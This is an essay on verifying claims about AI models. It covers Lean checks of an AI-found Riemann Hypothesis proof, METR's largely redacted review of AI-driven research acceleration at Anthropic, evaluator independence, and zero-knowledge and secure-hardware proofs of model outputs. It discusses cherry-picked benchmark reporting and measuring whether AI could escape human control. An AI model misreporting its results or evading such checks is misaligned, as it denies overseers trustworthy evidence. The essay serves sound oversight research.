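A program's approval is not enough, because a misleading file could pass the kernel's check. An author could define a slightly different "zeta function" and prove something easy about it, or declare the conclusion to be an axiom. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and no other, and the proof has to be valid.

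The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the Mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, in case someone had altered a definition.

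Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, which contains the bare proof. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted it, so it's unlikely that they all missed an error because of the same bug. One of them took less than 28 minutes. Two others have been formally proven, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The exported file could not run code, so a malicious program hidden in the original could not have interfered with these checks.

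Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the company's own product helped check its result. This is a small concern, because other people ran the same kinds of check and anyone can repeat them.

Checking the proof didn't require knowing Claude's architecture, training data or even its version. The proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, whereas a benchmark score depends on how someone ran the test. A company that publishes only the highest of 27 private chatbot ratings gives an inflated figure, but a proof found after many failed attempts is still valid. The theorem would be true even if Claude had memorized the whole argument from its training data.

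Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. KIberblick noted on November 22 that nobody yet understood the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25 and should make the proof easier to understand.

### What a correct proof leaves open

Companies also present such proofs as evidence of what their models can do, but a Lean check shows only that a correct proof exists, not how much help the model had. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quoted in November 2026. A reader can't tell from the 17 million lines which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude. A full record of their exchanges would make that much clearer.

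Anthropic made a stronger claim about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions. Computer scientists had widely believed that solving it takes exponential time, meaning that the worst-case running time doubles each time a certain number of variables is added. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic described an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. The company said an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

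Other computer scientists can check the algorithm by working through the argument for it. The claim of "no human input" is about what happened inside the company, like the claim that Heron's developer ran its benchmark only once. It also needs a definition, because somebody presumably chose the problem, wrote the first instruction and built the software around the model. It could mean that nobody gave hints after the model had started. An outsider would need the complete log, and the logs of any other runs on the same problem, to check even that.

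The number of failures matters for judging ability. If one company proves three of the five open problems it tries, and another proves three of 300, Lean would accept all six proofs, but the companies' success rates would be 60% and 1%. Cost also matters. A method that costs $10,000 per proof is useful to many more mathematicians than one that costs $10 million, and the finished proof doesn't show how much was spent on it.

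Lean also does not record where an idea came from. It tracks the formal theorems a proof uses, but not the papers a model learned from. This became a problem with OpenAI's October proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof passed a computer check, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it. But the committee also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on.

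Experts who know the earlier work can sometimes recognise borrowed ideas in a proof, as Epoch AI recognised an existing training method in GPT-6 Astra's experiments. With access to the training data, they could also search for papers they had never read, though a match would show only that the model could have learned the idea from that paper.

Most claims about AI models can't be checked this way. No one has a formal definition of "reasons like a graduate student" or "safe to release" that a computer could test against a model's behaviour. Machine checking works for model outputs that include the evidence needed to check them, such as a proof or the factors of a large number.

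### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Claims about how fast a company is improving its models are of the other kind, since most of the evidence is inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, saw forecasts for a future model, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

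METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

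METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's overall speed doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its speed without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old speed (2 − 0.8). METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration.

The two benchmark ratios make some acceleration likely, but they don't show how large it is. The best models are also close to the maximum score on these benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. A model can also improve quickly on tasks with clear answers without improving as quickly at open-ended research.

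### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

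| Part of the assessment | Position of an outside reader |
|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Can compare them with other testers' results |
| Scores of unreleased models | Can't rerun the tests |
| The ratio of 1.9 | Can assess the published method and its alternatives |
| The overall estimate of about 2 | Can't see most of the evidence METR relied on |
| AI's 80% share of the acceleration | Has to rely on METR's judgement |
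| The role of computing power | Has to trust METR's reading of internal data |

The scores of unreleased models affect the result considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models, which no outsider can test, make that argument hard to maintain.

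METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding, perhaps the one with the largest consequences, is even harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes with regret. A researcher who suspects that a chip shortage will slow progress can't see whether METR gave that possibility enough weight.

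Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. It disclosed that the check was dropped, but readers have no way to get the missing information.

Readers of METR's review are trusting an organisation that has some reasons to be careful and some to be lenient. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. The result worries people who fear that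 AI progress will get out of control, but it might well please an investor, so it isn't clearly bad for Anthropic.

### What confidential access revealed

Confidential review corrected the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

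The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

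Earlier reviews had found smaller problems of the same kind. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR also judged the survey too small and too poorly worded to provide much evidence about risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

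The terms of these reviews have varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review less informative, because the company might have blocked an unfavourable one. A right to redact does less damage as long as the reviewer can tell readers where something is missing.

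### The case for keeping evidence confidential

Anthropic explained its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published during METR's review. It said it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators "employee-like access" and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

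This argument is particularly strong for an assessment of AI research. A competitor could use an estimate of how much each new algorithm contributed to decide where to spend its money. If AI is speeding up its own development, publishing those details could speed it up elsewhere too, which is the most direct safety argument for secrecy. Confidentiality also makes companies more likely to agree to a review. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the assessment. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let people with power over the company see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

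Financial audits work in a similar way. Investors don't see a company's bank records, but they can rely on an auditor who has seen them. The EU's technical file is similar, since only the authorities can request it. However, financial auditors follow agreed accounting rules, and there are no equivalent rules for deciding how much of a company's progress came from AI.

### Conditions for a credible review

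In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and many people who run evaluation organisations and so have an interest in the outcome. The letter sets out five conditions, and METR's work at Anthropic met some more fully than others.

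| Condition | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings | METR took no payment and disclosed a conflict of interest, but Anthropic could redact |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
| Openness about methods, access, findings and evidence | METR described its process, but most of the key evidence is missing |
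| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR says that criticism could affect its access |
| Access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors | Extensive, but not unrestricted |

The letter would let a company make redactions, within a limited time, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic could probably justify many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property, so METR would not necessarily have published much more evidence under the letter's rule. But Anthropic's terms with METR allowed it to redact something merely because it was non-public, and the letter would not. A rule of this kind needs someone other than the company to decide whether an interest is critical.

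The signatories describe embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency, not a replacement for it, and they also want broader access for independent researchers. One reason is that an evaluator and a reader get different things from access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, makes this distinction in its title and asks how to make sure the results of such access are useful. For example, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, which is good evidence that it had the chance to find problems but doesn't show readers whether it interpreted an internal graph correctly.

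In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), giving her own views, argues that outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Her reasons are that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. If investigators did publish their evidence, readers would still have to trust that they were not lying, but could make up their own minds about difficult scientific judgements.

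Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that limited time and intellectual property make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods publicly but did not publish its prompts or code.

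Her argument applies well to the November assessment, which came out six weeks later. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about what it meant. More readers would be most useful in such a case, because they might notice an error or suggest an explanation that neither group had considered.

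Whether confidential review is good enough depends mainly on how much judgement a claim involves. If an inspector examines the computing records and reports that Heron's developer ran a benchmark only once, that is a fairly simple fact, and readers lose little by not seeing the records as long as the inspector is competent and honest. Estimating that AI caused 80% of an acceleration requires interpreting complicated evidence, and another competent, honest inspector might say 40%. For claims like that, a company that can't publish the evidence could at least show it to a second organisation and let both publish their estimates. It could also release the redacted figures after a year or two, once competitors had less to gain from them.

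### Proving which model gave an answer

For some claims, cryptography could replace trust in an inspector. For example, a company could prove a model's benchmark score without releasing the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how to do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it.

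Heron's developer would first publish a hash of the model's weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if any weight did. It would then run the model on the 500 chemistry questions and produce a proof that a model with this hash gave these answers. Anyone could verify the proof and mark the answers without seeing the weights, though the 2024 method does reveal the general type of architecture. If the company later attached similar proofs to the answers it gave customers, the customers could confirm that they were using the tested model.

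This would have been useful in the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, where the version on Chatbot Arena differed from the one Meta released. Anthropic used the same model family to test FlashProve, a prototype it announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it produced proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Maverick at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip. At that speed, a million-token benchmark would take about two and a half hours. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which seems practical for an occasional test but not for every conversation with a popular chatbot.

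Another approach, secure hardware, needs less computation. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program and data they used. An outside tester could put the harness and the questions in that area, and the company could add its weights, without either side seeing the other's material. Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody had broken the chip's protection.

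Both methods prove that a particular calculation took place. The company could still have tested 27 models and proved only the best score, or trained the model on the questions beforehand. A proof rules out those possibilities only if the company also commits in advance to records of its other runs and its training data, and someone can check that the records are complete.
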